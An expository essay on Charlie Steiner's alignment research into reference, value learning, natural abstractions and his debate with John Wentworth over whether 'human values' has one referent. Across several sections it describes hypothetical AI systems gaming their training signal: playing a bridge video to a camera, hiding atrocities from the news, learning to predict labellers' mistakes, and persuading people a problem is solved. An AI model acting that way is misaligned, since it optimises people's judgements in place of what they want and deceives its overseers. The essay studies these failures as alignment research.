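# Charlie Steiner on reference, abstraction and reductionism in AI alignment

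## What it takes to point an AI at what people mean

Charlie Steiner is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. He has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much of the field's theoretical work first appears. Since 2018 he has repeatedly asked in his posts and comments whether "human values" refers to a single thing in the world that an AI could find and aim at.

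We need a way to point an AI at what people mean because nobody can write human values down in full. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people, and if a programmer forbids one harmful method, the system will look for another. Nobody can write explicit rules for recognising a cat in a video either, but, as Soares points out, engineers can train a recogniser on labelled clips. In value learning, the AI similarly infers what people want from evidence such as examples, choices or answers to questions.

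Suppose an engineer wants an AI to build good bridges but cannot say exactly what makes a bridge good. She shows it labeled examples of sound bridges and failures. This is an extensional definition, which defines a concept by examples instead of by a rule. Whether it works depends on reference, the relation between a word, gesture or example and the thing it is meant to pick out. In *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* (2018), Steiner compares the examples to a pointing finger, which the AI may study instead of finding the thing being pointed at.

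The bridge example comes from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. His *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) describes how teaching an AI to build good bridges can go wrong. An AI that judges success by its camera images could play a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Demski considers a better design, in which the AI first learns a model of the physical world and then learns which states of that model count as good. Playing the video no longer works, because the model contains a screen and no bridge. But the AI could still interpret the labels as meaning "the situations that people labelled as good bridges". This interpretation fits the examples at least as well as "good bridges" does, and more examples cannot rule it out, because the engineer would have to label the same case both good and bad.

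### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, also an independent alignment researcher, gave the difficulty a more general form in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which started an exchange with Steiner over whether "tree" and "human values" name real patterns. Wentworth starts from an idealised person who has a model of causes and effects, assigns probabilities sensibly, and has a utility function, which gives every state of affairs a number for how good it is. The person picks the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the variables in the person's own model of the world. Because the idealised person is free of bias and confusion, human irrationality cannot explain any problem that arises.

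Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning that the person infers them rather than observes them directly. People infer a tree from the light that reaches their eyes, and a mood from a smile. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The latent variables are also the ones people care about. For example, they want their friends to be happy, and what looks like a smile may be a grimace.

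People also want the real thing, not their own estimate of it. Wentworth gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. We can hope that this person has lived happily since, even if we never find out. The idealised person can at least try to compute the expected value E[u(X)], but may never learn the true value of u(X).

An observer can't recover the function u from people's choices either. Suppose u is a sum of terms, one for each part of the world, and a decision affects only the third part. The person then compares the possible values of the third term and ignores the rest. This is how people can value the happiness of strangers without thinking about each of them. But an observer who sees only the choices learns nothing about the terms they don't affect.

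Suppose an AI learns from the person's judgements by showing pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that seldom makes the news. The person does not notice and ranks that world level with a peaceful one. When the pictures do show mass graves, usually in a news broadcast, the person ranks that world lower. The AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news. It has optimised the person's estimate of u(X), which differs from u(X) itself.

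One could ask the person to rank the AI's planned actions instead of pictures. Wentworth thinks this fails too, because people cannot trace all the consequences of an action and their understanding of the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into that understanding at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

So the AI should aim at u(X) itself. This raises a deeper problem, because X belongs to the person's model and the AI has a different, presumably better one. If the AI adopts the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes, but if it keeps its own, the variables that u needs as inputs may be missing. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's head, if any do, and what "correspond" means.

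A similar problem can arise within a single machine. Soares describes programmers who train a system to make diamond, labelling outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the system adopts a nuclear model of physics, so its ontology, the set of objects and categories in which it describes the world, has protons, neutrons and electrons as its basic objects instead of atoms. It may then find no carbon anywhere and become indifferent between nearly all outcomes. A chemist would immediately recognise a nucleus with six protons as the old carbon atom, but how to build a system that reliably makes the same identification is an open problem.

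Diamond still corresponds to something in the new physics. Wentworth's harder case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts, which may not exist. Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), strengthens the example to rule out the answer that a helpful AI need do nothing if there are no ghosts. In this version, nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and honesty, diligence and not murdering one's relatives all rest on this. On learning that ghosts do not exist, people might keep the rules and drop the explanation. They might throw out everything the ghosts had justified and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing, or they might sort through their values one by one. They might also distrust their own first reaction. The AI cannot simply look up what its users want, because they would need help working it out.

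### Abstraction as information at a distance

Wentworth thinks that some latent variables, such as "tree", match something in the world, unlike "ghost". An alien with a completely different picture of the world could still notice the repeating pattern and work out that it can learn about one tree by examining another. To say in general when a concept matches something in this way, he needed a definition of abstraction.

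An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps what is useful for prediction and drops the rest, as a street map drops the potholes and keeps the routes. Useful for which predictions, though? If one may choose the questions to suit the summary, any summary passes. Wentworth's answer is to fix the questions by distance. Let X now stand for some chunk of the physical world, and let f(X) be a summary of it. The summary is enough if

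P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far from X.

A summary of X predicts a faraway Y as well as the full details of X do. "Far" means that other, noisy variables lie between X and Y and obscure X's details. When someone types 4+3 into a computer, the exact voltages in the arithmetic circuit affect parts a few microns away, but what appears on the screen depends only on the numbers.

A gas in a sealed, insulated box is an example of this definition. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and a full description X lists a position and a velocity for each. Let Y be the reading on a pressure gauge some time later. The molecules collide constantly, and every collision magnifies any small uncertainty about their positions and velocities, so the original details soon become useless for prediction. The collisions cannot change the number of molecules, their total energy or the volume of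 the box, so these three numbers remain useful, and they are f(X). They fix the temperature, and the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, then gives the pressure P from the volume V, the amount of gas n, the temperature T and a constant R.

The equality is approximate in practice. Someone with perfect knowledge of every molecule and unlimited computing power could do better than the summary, but the slightest initial uncertainty destroys the advantage. Wentworth has since proved a general result of this kind. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, only information that is passed along almost perfectly intact matters over a long distance. He calls this the telephone theorem and describes it in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

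Wentworth argued that pressure would be natural even for someone who cared only about the later position of one particular particle and had to predict it from earlier data on the gas. To a very good approximation, only the usual summary variables connect the earlier state to the later one. He was replying to Martín Soto, who had suggested that pressure matters only to creatures who care about bulk matter, in a conversation Soto published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024).

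### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A natural abstraction is one that a wide range of learning systems would arrive at because of how the world is built. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth proposes that most human concepts are of this kind, and he splits the proposal into parts that could fail separately:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away.
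- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds and learning systems come to use approximately the same summaries.

The gas example supports the first of these but offers little support for the other two. Wentworth treated the hypothesis as an empirical claim and wrote in 2021 that the tools for testing it did not yet exist.

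Babies, he notes, learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. He estimates in the AXRP interview that a brute-force learner, which considers every possible way of sorting images into apples and non-apples, would need something like 2 to the power of a million labelled pictures. A baby must therefore start with a short list of things a word could plausibly mean, and natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from. This is good evidence that people share some such list, but weaker evidence that an AI would share it too, since babies and their parents have the same kind of brain.

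If the hypothesis is true, alignment becomes much easier. The variables in a person's model and the AI's model would largely be the same, and the pointers problem would reduce to matching them up. Researchers could hope to find the human concepts inside a neural network and specify them precisely. A few examples would be enough to pick one out because natural abstractions are roughly discrete, as Wentworth adds in the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. There is no second natural concept of snow arbitrarily close to the first, so pointing approximately at the right one is enough to identify it. People who have never encountered snow may lack the concept, and others may divide it more finely, but two people who both have it will not have slightly different versions without knowing it.

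### Two senses of reductionism

Reductionism is the view that everyday things consist entirely of physics. People arguing about human values tend to conflate it with a second, much stronger claim.

People consist of atoms, so the physical details of a person and their surroundings completely determine what that person values. Wentworth grants this in passing when he writes that the things he values are in principle a function of the low-level state of the world, and Steiner does not dispute it. But this does not imply that there is exactly one correct rule for reading a person's values off their physical state. Several rules could each take the same atoms as input, account equally well for what the person does, and differ on what the person wants.

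Both claims roughly hold for pressure, because it comes from molecules striking the walls of a container and physicists agree on how to calculate it. Depression is less clear-cut. Demski notes that people talk about it as one hidden condition, while many psychologists see a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. Both descriptions concern the same patient and the same neurons, but an AI that used only the second would have no variable called "depression" to reduce. If it tried to optimize for the word anyway, it might just convince everyone that depression had been cured.

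Steiner accepts the first claim about values and rejects the second. In *Goodhart: Endgame* (2021) he argues that knowing the exact state of his brain "still leaves room for different inferences about what I want". If "human values" were a natural abstraction in Wentworth's discrete sense, the structure of the world would single out one of the candidate translations. But the natural abstraction hypothesis could hold for trees and gases and fail for values. One commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post found it more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", reasoning that people's idea of justice probably depends on inherited social instincts as well as on the outside world.

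## 2018–2019: treating reference as a skill an AI could learn separately

In 2018, before he came to doubt that a person's values have one correct description, Steiner was looking for a way to convey people's idea of the right thing to a machine. He planned three posts on how an AI could learn what people's words and examples refer to, but published only the first, on few-shot learning, in July 2018. By February 2019 he had given up on the plan, and Steiner's *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (2019) uses the unpublished drafts to explain why.

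### The three-part AI

The 2018 post describes an imaginary AI with three parts:

1. An unsupervised learning algorithm, which needs no labels, builds a model of the world from the AI's observations and learns to predict how the world will change.
2. A supervised algorithm takes a few examples that people have labelled as good behaviour and learns to classify which sequences of states in the model are good.
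3. A planner follows whatever strategies lead, according to the model, to states that the classifier rates as strongly good.

Demski's improved bridge-builder has the same design, which Demski calls model-utility learning. The design is appealing because the AI does most of its learning before anyone labels anything. An AI that has watched thousands of rivers, lorries and bridges may already have a concept close to "sound bridge", and a few examples might be enough to pick it out. The design also offers a way to cope with a change of ontology like the one in Soares's diamond example. Demski explains in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that when the world-model changes, the AI can retrain the classifier on the old examples.

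Nobody knew how to build the three parts, but Steiner argued that the AI would fail even if each of them worked. One reason is that the classifier could learn the wrong features. Image recognisers detect the texture of a dog's fur or the shape of its eye but miss its overall outline, and they may treat grass in the background as a feature of dogs. A classifier for good behaviour could likewise miss much of what people value and rely on something irrelevant that the examples had in common. Like extra data, a world-model learned from unlabelled data makes such mistakes rarer, but it does not guarantee that the AI learns the human concept.

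The AI might also describe the world at a different level of abstraction. People group atoms into objects and explain one another's behaviour by motives. For an AI that groups things differently, the strongest similarity among the examples could be one that the people who chose them never considered.

The last failure is the pointing-finger problem, in which the AI learns what people put in the training set instead of what is good. Steiner imagines "marketing examples" that are persuasive without being good, and a pattern of flashing lights that would make a person press the button to add it to the set. Better learning algorithms should reduce the first failure, but they make this one worse, because a cleverer AI is more likely to work out where its examples came from.

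Demski also considers asking people to judge made-up cases, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is around to evaluate them. This would rule out the hypothesis that "good bridge" means the situations people labelled during training, but not the hypothesis that it means "whatever people would label a good bridge if asked", which predicts their answers about imaginary worlds too. The AI would also have to explain its concepts in terms that people understand, which Demski regards as a large, separate problem.

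### Looking for help in philosophy

Steiner thought that all these failures came from the AI's inability to interpret references. Philosophers have written about reference for more than a century, so he looked in their work for a procedure, but was disappointed. He complained that most of them treat reference as a property of sentences. If several people are called Vanya Ivanova, for example, some philosophers see a serious problem in how a spoken sentence about Vanya Ivanova refers to the right one. A computer cannot detect a property like that. Steiner wanted to know the steps a listener takes to work out who the speaker means.

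He found work in the tradition of Paul Grice more promising. Grice studied how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says by assuming the speaker is trying to be helpful. If someone says some of the guests have left, we conclude that others are still there. But even the work of philosophers Steiner admired in this area, such as Kent Bach, was not precise enough for a programmer to use.

That complaint is reasonable from someone who wants to build a machine, but it leaves out the purpose of the question about Vanya Ivanova. Explaining how listeners reach an answer doesn't establish when the answer is right, and anyone who trains an AI to interpret references needs a way to score its answers. Steiner's next draft ran into trouble with this scoring.

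### Reference as a game

In the second draft, "Reference as a game", Steiner put off the question of what a person really intends, since it may have no unique answer. Steiner instead proposed training an AI on a game in which it sees a few objects and has to find the category that would be obvious to a human.

He illustrated what the AI would need with the example of an ancient Roman. You can use gestures and broken Latin to get a Roman to pick out horses. The word "equus" carries only a dozen or so bits, enough to choose one item from a list of about four thousand, although a program that recognises horses might be very long. Potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, is physically much simpler than a horse. But to explain it to the Roman, you would first have to teach him a good deal of chemistry and physics, so your description would be many times longer than "equus". The necessary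 length of a label depends on what the listener already knows. An AI that played the game well would need short labels for concepts obvious to humans and longer ones for concepts alien to them.

If one concept's label is k bits shorter than another's, the AI assigns it 2ᵏ times the probability before seeing any examples. Steiner saw that this advantage, however large, is not enough if an unwanted concept reliably fits the data better.

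An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly the advantage can run out. Suppose "good" has a 30-bit head start over "what humans would label good", which makes it about a billion times more probable at the outset. Suppose also that people mislabel 2% of the examples. The concept "good" gives no clue to which labels are mistakes, so an AI using it can at best give each correct label a probability of 98% and each wrong one 2%. A correct label then costs the hypothesis log₂(1/0.98), or about 0.03 bits, and a wrong one costs log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.64 bits. The average cost per example is

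0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.644 ≈ 0.14 bits.

"What humans would label good" predicts every label, including the mistakes, so it needs no extra bits to encode them. It makes up its 30-bit disadvantage after about 30 / 0.1414 ≈ 212 examples, and after a thousand it is more than 110 bits ahead. Careful labelling only delays the catch-up, to roughly 2,600 examples if one label in a thousand is wrong.

The calculation assumes that the AI can foresee each mistake, perhaps because it knows which pictures fool people and when they get tired. An AI that could not foresee any mistakes would gain nothing from the second hypothesis. Steiner therefore expected the problem to appear only once the AI was very smart and operating outside its training conditions. By then a developer might have seen it play the game well for a long time. He concluded that the game itself was wrong, because the best possible player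 learns to predict which examples people will give, including the mistaken ones.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Steiner hoped to fix the game by borrowing from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning watches someone act and infers a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes that the person's behaviour seems to maximise. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two flaws in using this method for alignment. The first is that the robot may adopt the person's reward as its own, so a robot that watches people get coffee in the morning might want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the human's reward. The second is that the method assumes the person acts as if no robot were watching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee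 would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, even though this is a slow way to get a cup.

CIRL turns the situation into a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. At each step both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these as it watches the human act. Since the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

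In one of the paper's examples, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human moves first and can make two items in total. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so if she were acting alone she would make two staples. But the robot would infer a strong preference from this and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own move, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

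Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid before the robot acted alone. They compared two ways of steering across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. When the human collected as much reward as possible, it tended to head for the best spot and stay there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The robot did better afterwards when the human chose a route to be informative. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. In their larger problems, the humans still taught, and the robots collected more reward for them by interpreting their actions as teaching.

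Steiner wanted the same thing for reference. If someone shows the AI strawberries and leaves out plastic ones, that choice is a move in the game that indicates plastic strawberries don't count, even though a realistic one could fool the person. This is close to Grice's idea that listeners rely on the speaker trying to be helpful. Steiner described ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as copying whatever generated the data, which is a little unfair, since that method also looks for a reward behind the behaviour. His description does fit a classifier that only learns to predict people's labels, like the one in the three-part AI.

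### Who is the other player?

While working out this idea, Steiner noticed that it was circular. The designer has to specify which humans the AI should treat as the other player and cooperate with. "But doing that specification is itself a reference!" he wrote in his notes. The designer has to get the AI to pick out part of the world, which is the ability the game was supposed to teach.

This problem does not arise in the mathematics of CIRL, because the game's definition lists H's possible actions and the robot sees each action as H's. A real robot receives signals from cameras and keyboards, and the cause of a keystroke could be a finger, an engineer, the company that employs her, or the engineer together with the advertisement that changed her mind. Steiner developed the point a few months later in *The artificial intentional stance* (2019), where he notes that the process behind the AI's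 inputs is ultimately the whole universe. An AI that models one part of the universe as its partner may choose a part that doesn't correspond to a person. If it chooses the entire process that produces the labels, including mistakes, it could end up with "what humans would label good" again.

Engineers can always fix the boundary by hand by declaring that certain keystrokes are the human's actions, as the simulations in effect do. That may work well until the AI can model more of the world than the designers allowed for. The AI also has to recognize the human as someone with aims who sometimes fails to act on them, and for that it already needs a good understanding of people. A person is arguably easier to point at than goodness, being a compact physical object, but locating the body isn't enough.

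### The intentional stance

Steiner's view of reference was changing at the same time. Three weeks before the retrospective, *Philosophy as low-energy approximation* (Steiner, 2019) compared philosophy with the physics of superconductors. When a material gets cold enough, physicists can stop tracking every atom and use a simpler description with its own basic quantities. This description works only within a certain range of conditions. Steiner thought the same was true of the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Beliefs, meanings and references are basic elements of this approximate description of people but don't appear in a list of a person's atoms.

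On this view, it makes little sense to look for the true nature of reference, and we can learn little from our intuitions about extreme thought experiments, because such cases push an approximation beyond the range where it works. Steiner's example was Twin Earth, an imagined counterpart of our planet that Hilary Putnam used to examine what beliefs are about. A commenter named TAG objected that if an approximation fails in extreme cases, we have learned that we need a better one. The objection matters for value learning because a powerful AI could create situations unlike any that people have faced. Steiner replied that there may be no such thing as "what we really value in all possible physical situations", in which case no better theory would find it.

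If reference belongs to a way of describing people, an AI has to learn that way of describing them. Steiner called this the artificial intentional stance. Suppose an AI has built the most accurate model of the world it can, and you want it to understand that you want to eat a strawberry. Adding a rule that you are an agent with desires isn't enough, because the strawberry you want is something to pick, buy or eat, and the AI's model may contain only biochemistry and particles. The AI also needs a human-like description of the strawberry and of eating. In *The AI is the model* (2019), Steiner sums this up as "abstraction is contagious". He had once hoped to extract a person's preferences as a separate object and give it to a planner. He now thought that such an object, written out over whole histories of the world, would be too large to build, and that the planner would have to keep using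 the AI's model of people.

It is hard to train an AI to take this stance. In *Training human models is an unsolved problem* (2019), Steiner considers a model in which people always act in their own best interest. Their behaviour then implies that they value lottery tickets in themselves and like driving without seatbelts. If the model allows for laziness and bias, many different sets of values fit the same behaviour. Rewarding the AI for accurate predictions doesn't identify the right set, because the most accurate predictions may come from a description closer to biology or physics, with no values in it. Steiner had believed that the right model of humans, trained to predict well, would learn their values automatically, but he now suspected that no such model existed.

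A reader of *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* (2019), another of Steiner's posts, thought this argument proved too much, since every brain stores concepts in its own way, yet travellers learn the values of people in foreign countries. Steiner answered that people who agree about everyday cases can still disagree widely about trolley problems or visions of utopia. Today, a wish to be healthy and a wish to keep one's organs in their present state lead to much the same choices. With better technology, the first might be compatible with becoming a cyborg, but the second would not. The traveller's success is good evidence that a learner can pick up ordinary values without copying anyone's brain, but weaker evidence of how an AI would extend those values to new situations.

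### Heaps and goodness

In the third draft, "Passing the buck to human intuition", Steiner tried to model people on their own terms, with their associations, rules of thumb and spoken reasoning. The more detail he included, the harder it became to find any single part that was "the values". He compared goodness to the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Nobody has an explicit definition, and what people call a heap depends on the context. This does not bother people, and no one is trying to discover the essence of heaps so that an AI can judge them correctly. Judgements of what is good also shift with context, yet people tend to assume that goodness has an essence that someone could extract and put into a machine.

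Even an AI that copied a person's whole mental map and found "goodness" on it would still have to use that concept to make decisions. It could decide as a human would, but humans often decide badly. It could treat goodness as a substance to maximise, like diamond, or as a procedure to follow, but either way someone would have to translate the human concept into terms the AI can plan with. Steiner admitted in the retrospective that he still had little idea how to do this. He was more confident about the mistake in his original plan, which was to assume that the three-part AI was sound except for one missing skill, and that he could work out how reference functions and then add it. Interpreting a reference turned out to require a deep understanding of the person making it, so the AI would have to start by modelling humans.

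## 2020: arguing with John Wentworth over whether "tree" and "human values" name real patterns

When Wentworth published *The Pointers Problem* in 2020, Steiner had already concluded that an AI must model people before it can interpret what they point at. He commented that one part of the problem is easier in the real world than in Wentworth's idealised version. Wentworth's imaginary person has exactly one utility function, but Steiner thought real people have no such function. The two then argued about whether "human values" picks out something definite, as "tree" seems to.

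### Why "tree" passes the test

People can have a concept that matches nothing in the world. Besides ghosts, Wentworth mentions the perpetual motion machine, which people can describe in detail although physics almost certainly rules it out. There is better reason to think "tree" matches something real, because the concept helps even Wentworth's alien make predictions.

Prediction is a good test because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A carpenter and a birdwatcher care about trees for different reasons, but both can use what they know about one tree to predict things about another. In the discussion of *People who want different things might make different abstractions*, a defender of natural abstractions similarly argues that two people with opposite tastes still agree on what food is, and that each prefers the food that tastes good to them. The same commenter denies that "good"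 and "bad" are objective states of a system.

That answer helps Wentworth with trees and food, but it also shows that these examples can establish little about values. In his notation u(X), trees and food belong to X, the things people have preferences about, while the preferences themselves are in u. An AI could share every concept in X with us and still face several candidates for u.

If you know that your neighbour values her garden, you can predict that she will water it, worry about a drought and ask someone to look after it while she is away. These predictions would fail if the word "values" didn't correspond to something. But you could predict much of the same behaviour from an account of her habits or of the reward signals in her brain, and these accounts may differ on what she would want if a machine offered to do the gardening.

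### Abstractions used on humans

In his first comment, Steiner said that people have neither a unique set of "True Values" nor a unique model of the world, so we can't require an AI to maximise the True Values. We can instead ask it to model humans, set conditions on how it models them, and have it satisfy the values that appear in the model. Steiner found this "a bit reassuring". He expected the advantage to grow as the imaginary person became more realistic: someone who had poor insight into her own mind, faced unfamiliar situations, and had opinions about which of her habits were mere bias.

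Wentworth suspected that he was missing the point. He replied that people certainly use several levels of abstraction, but that this is different from having several distinct models of the world. He added that a mind made of competing parts would not make the problem easier, since his idealised model could be extended to include them. And if a person really had more than one set of values, it seemed that the AI in Steiner's proposal would pick one and satisfy it, which looked wrong to Wentworth.

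Steiner answered that he meant "not multiple abstractions used by humans, multiple abstractions used on humans". The first kind are the concepts in a person's head, such as "tree" or "friend". An observer needs the second kind to describe her, which involves deciding what counts as an action, which actions express a desire, and which are slips. If someone stays up scrolling through her phone but says she would rather be asleep, she could want to scroll and be fooling herself about sleep, or she could want to sleep and have a bad habit. Both descriptions fit what she does and says, and her own concepts of "phone" and "sleep" are the same in each.

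He compared the choice of description to choosing a fraction to stand for pi:

| Fraction | Decimal value | Error | Error in the circumference of a circle 1 km across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.1416 | 142 m |
| 22/7 | 3.142857… | 0.00126 | 1.26 m |
| 355/113 | 3.14159292… | 0.00000027 | 0.27 mm |

A person laying out a flower bed can approximate pi as 3, while an engineer may want 355/113. Pi has no single true rational approximation, because the best choice depends on how many extra digits the added precision is worth. Steiner thought human values were similar, except that they involve "approximately one bajillion" trade-offs instead of one.

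The comparison explains well how several descriptions can be good without one being correct. But Wentworth could reply that pi itself has an exact value. We can calculate the errors in the table only because that value exists, and a longer fraction can always get closer to it. If human values worked like that, the AI would have a single target and would only need a better approximation.

Steiner needs the analogy to break down here. An increasingly precise description of a person eventually becomes a list of atoms, in which nothing is labelled as a value. The extra precision improves predictions of her movements but brings the observer no closer to a final answer about what she wants. The lack of an exact target also complicates a common worry about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*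 cites the law as a reason why an approximate value function is almost never good enough. Steiner later asked what the function was supposed to approximate.

In his next reply, Wentworth granted that values might leave some options unranked against each other. Such a ranking is a partial order, which one can represent as a committee of agents who each have a complete ranking. The committee prefers one option to another only if every member does. Suppose one member scores options A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, and another scores them at 1, 3 and 0. The committee prefers both A and B to C but has no preference between A and B.

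Each member still has a utility function over latent variables, so the pointers problem returns for each of them. If both members care about the happiness of ghosts, the gap in their joint ranking doesn't help the AI decide what to do about ghosts. Wentworth is right about this, and it limits how much easier Steiner's version can be. The AI no longer has to find one true utility function, but it still has to connect the human concepts in its chosen model to the world. The designers also have to specify which models of a person are acceptable, with only their own judgement to guide them.

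### The robot with a written goal

Wentworth accepted that human values make no sense at the level of atoms, and that one can interpret the same body as wanting different things at different levels. But he denied that "human values" therefore lacks a unique referent, and he thought this was the main disagreement.

His example was a robot that he has programmed with a utility function and a model of the world. Suppose the function counts stacked boxes. At the level of atoms, the robot's goals are no more real than a person's. Someone who studied only its circuits or machine instructions might attribute different goals to it, and its arm might contain a small control loop whose only apparent goal is to hold a steady angle. Yet "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot" refers to one thing, because the phrase expresses a concept in Wentworth's model of the world, and that model already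 specifies the level at which the concept applies.

This defeats one simple argument for Steiner's view. A phrase about a system isn't necessarily ambiguous just because an observer can describe the system in many ways, since the speaker's concept may rule out most of those descriptions. For example, when Wentworth talks about his robot's utility function, he is obviously not talking about the control loop in its arm.

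But somebody wrote down the robot's function, stored it separately from the rest of the program, and can open the file and read it. A human brain has no such file. Evolution and upbringing shaped desires, habits and moral opinions together, and nobody marked some of the results as values and the rest as errors.

Steiner had already set this case apart in the comment Wentworth was replying to. There he contrasts humans with a Cartesian agent, one whose mind is cleanly separated from the world it acts on. With some insight into its own workings, such an agent might say that its values are whatever its mind's machinery specifies as its values. Steiner argued that people can't take that shortcut. They have to specify their values through their effect on behaviour, and so need to decide which parts of the world count as "human behaviour". The robot is a physical machine, so it isn't Cartesian,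 but its written function offers the same shortcut.

Behaviour alone can't replace the missing file, as a short derivation by Wentworth in the same comment section shows. Let L stand for the latent variables, O for what a person observes and A for her actions. She acts to maximise the expected value of u(L, O, A). Now define a second function by averaging over everything she can't observe:

v(O, A) = E[u(L, O, A) | O, A].

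The expected values of u and v are equal however she chooses her actions, so a person who wanted v would behave exactly like one who wanted u, even though v contains no latent variables.

Suppose Anna values her friend's happiness at 1. She thinks there is a 90% chance that he is happy if he smiles unprompted and a 30% chance if she has paid him to smile. Beth does not care about happiness. She values an unprompted smile at 0.9 and a paid one at 0.3, and has a matching number for everything else she might see. Beth will make the same choices as Anna, no matter how long anyone watches them. If Anna and Beth were robots, someone could open their files and see the difference.

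Nobody would seriously describe a real person as Beth, and Wentworth can reasonably ask why not. One answer is that "Anna wants her friend to be happy" is a short description, whereas Beth's description needs a separate number for every way a smile can come about. Preferring simple descriptions in terms of natural concepts rules out many absurd candidates. It helps much less with the woman scrolling through her phone, because "she wants to scroll but fools herself" and "she wants to sleep but has a bad habit" are about equally simple.

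Another commenter cited Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. A man walks into a room and kisses a woman who is his girlfriend, the tallest woman present, and the woman in pink nearest the door. He intended to kiss his girlfriend, and could say so. The example supports Wentworth because one description is plainly right even though all three fit his movements. It also supports Steiner's point about modelling, since an observer who knew nothing about human relationships could not tell which description to choose.

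Philosophers had a similar dispute about language decades earlier. Hilary Putnam argued that one can nearly always make a consistent theory true by choosing what its words refer to, even if nobody intended them to refer to those things. If someone proposed an extra rule for what words refer to, he replied that it was just more theory, whose words could be reassigned too. David Lewis answered that reference also depends on the world, because some properties are more natural than others and the intended interpretation assigns words to the natural ones.

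Wentworth argues, much as Lewis does, that "tree" names a strong pattern in the world, available to anyone who tries to predict things. This is convincing for trees, which existed and had rings long before anybody named them. It works for "human values" only if one possible description of a person is much more natural than the others. The robot example shows that a system can have one definite goal and many possible descriptions, but it doesn't show whether people are such systems. A robot that learned its behaviour from millions of examples would be a closer comparison, and its builder could no longer settle what its goal was by pointing to the function she wrote.

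Even the box-stacking robot raises part of the original problem. Its function takes "box" as an input, which is a latent variable in the robot's model. If someone hands the robot a crate with no lid, reading the file may not reveal whether the crate counts as a box. Wentworth noted that saying exactly what his phrase corresponds to in the physical world is an instance of the pointers problem.

### Whether an AI should keep human concepts

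If an accurate description of the world needs only physics, an AI might have no use for "table" or "happiness". In the same discussion, a commenter suggested that the AI should simply work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and then use them. People can want tables whether or not tables appear in fundamental physics.

Demski agreed, but said few people designed AI systems this way. Demski's earlier proposal along these lines, *Policy Alignment*, had met strong resistance in 2018, apparently from people who thought an AI should use its own, better concepts. Demski blamed this partly on "overly reductionist world-views", since people who think tables and happiness aren't real at the bottom level may take an AI's use of those concepts as a sign that it is stupid or insane. Demski also accepted some of the blame for having written about whose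 beliefs the AI should use, when the deeper issue was whose categories it should use.

Demski describes the mistake of treating a concept as false because it is absent from physics. Neither Steiner nor Wentworth makes this mistake, and Demski's remark doesn't settle their dispute, because people could endorse more than one way of adjusting their concepts.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, set out in a later review of Wentworth's post how values might survive a change to a more detailed picture of the world. Start with a coarse model whose states are the ones the person cares about, and a reward r for each of them. Any more detailed hypothesis about the world must come with a map ι, which assigns every detailed state s to a coarse state. The reward for a detailed state is then

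r(ι(s)).

If the detailed hypothesis says that one state leads to another, the coarse model must allow the corresponding change between the states they map to. Kosoy leaves the coarse model vague about what happens next so that many different worlds can fit it. A person who learns that her garden consists of atoms can still value it, because arrangements of atoms map to "garden in bloom" or "garden dead".

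Kosoy's construction shows that reduction to physics need not destroy values. It also makes Steiner's objection precise, because two maps could agree about everything that has happened so far and disagree about something new, such as whether a person on a perfect antidepressant is "happy" or "sedated". Kosoy lists a related question as open, which is what one can guarantee about learning when observations cannot distinguish two hypotheses.

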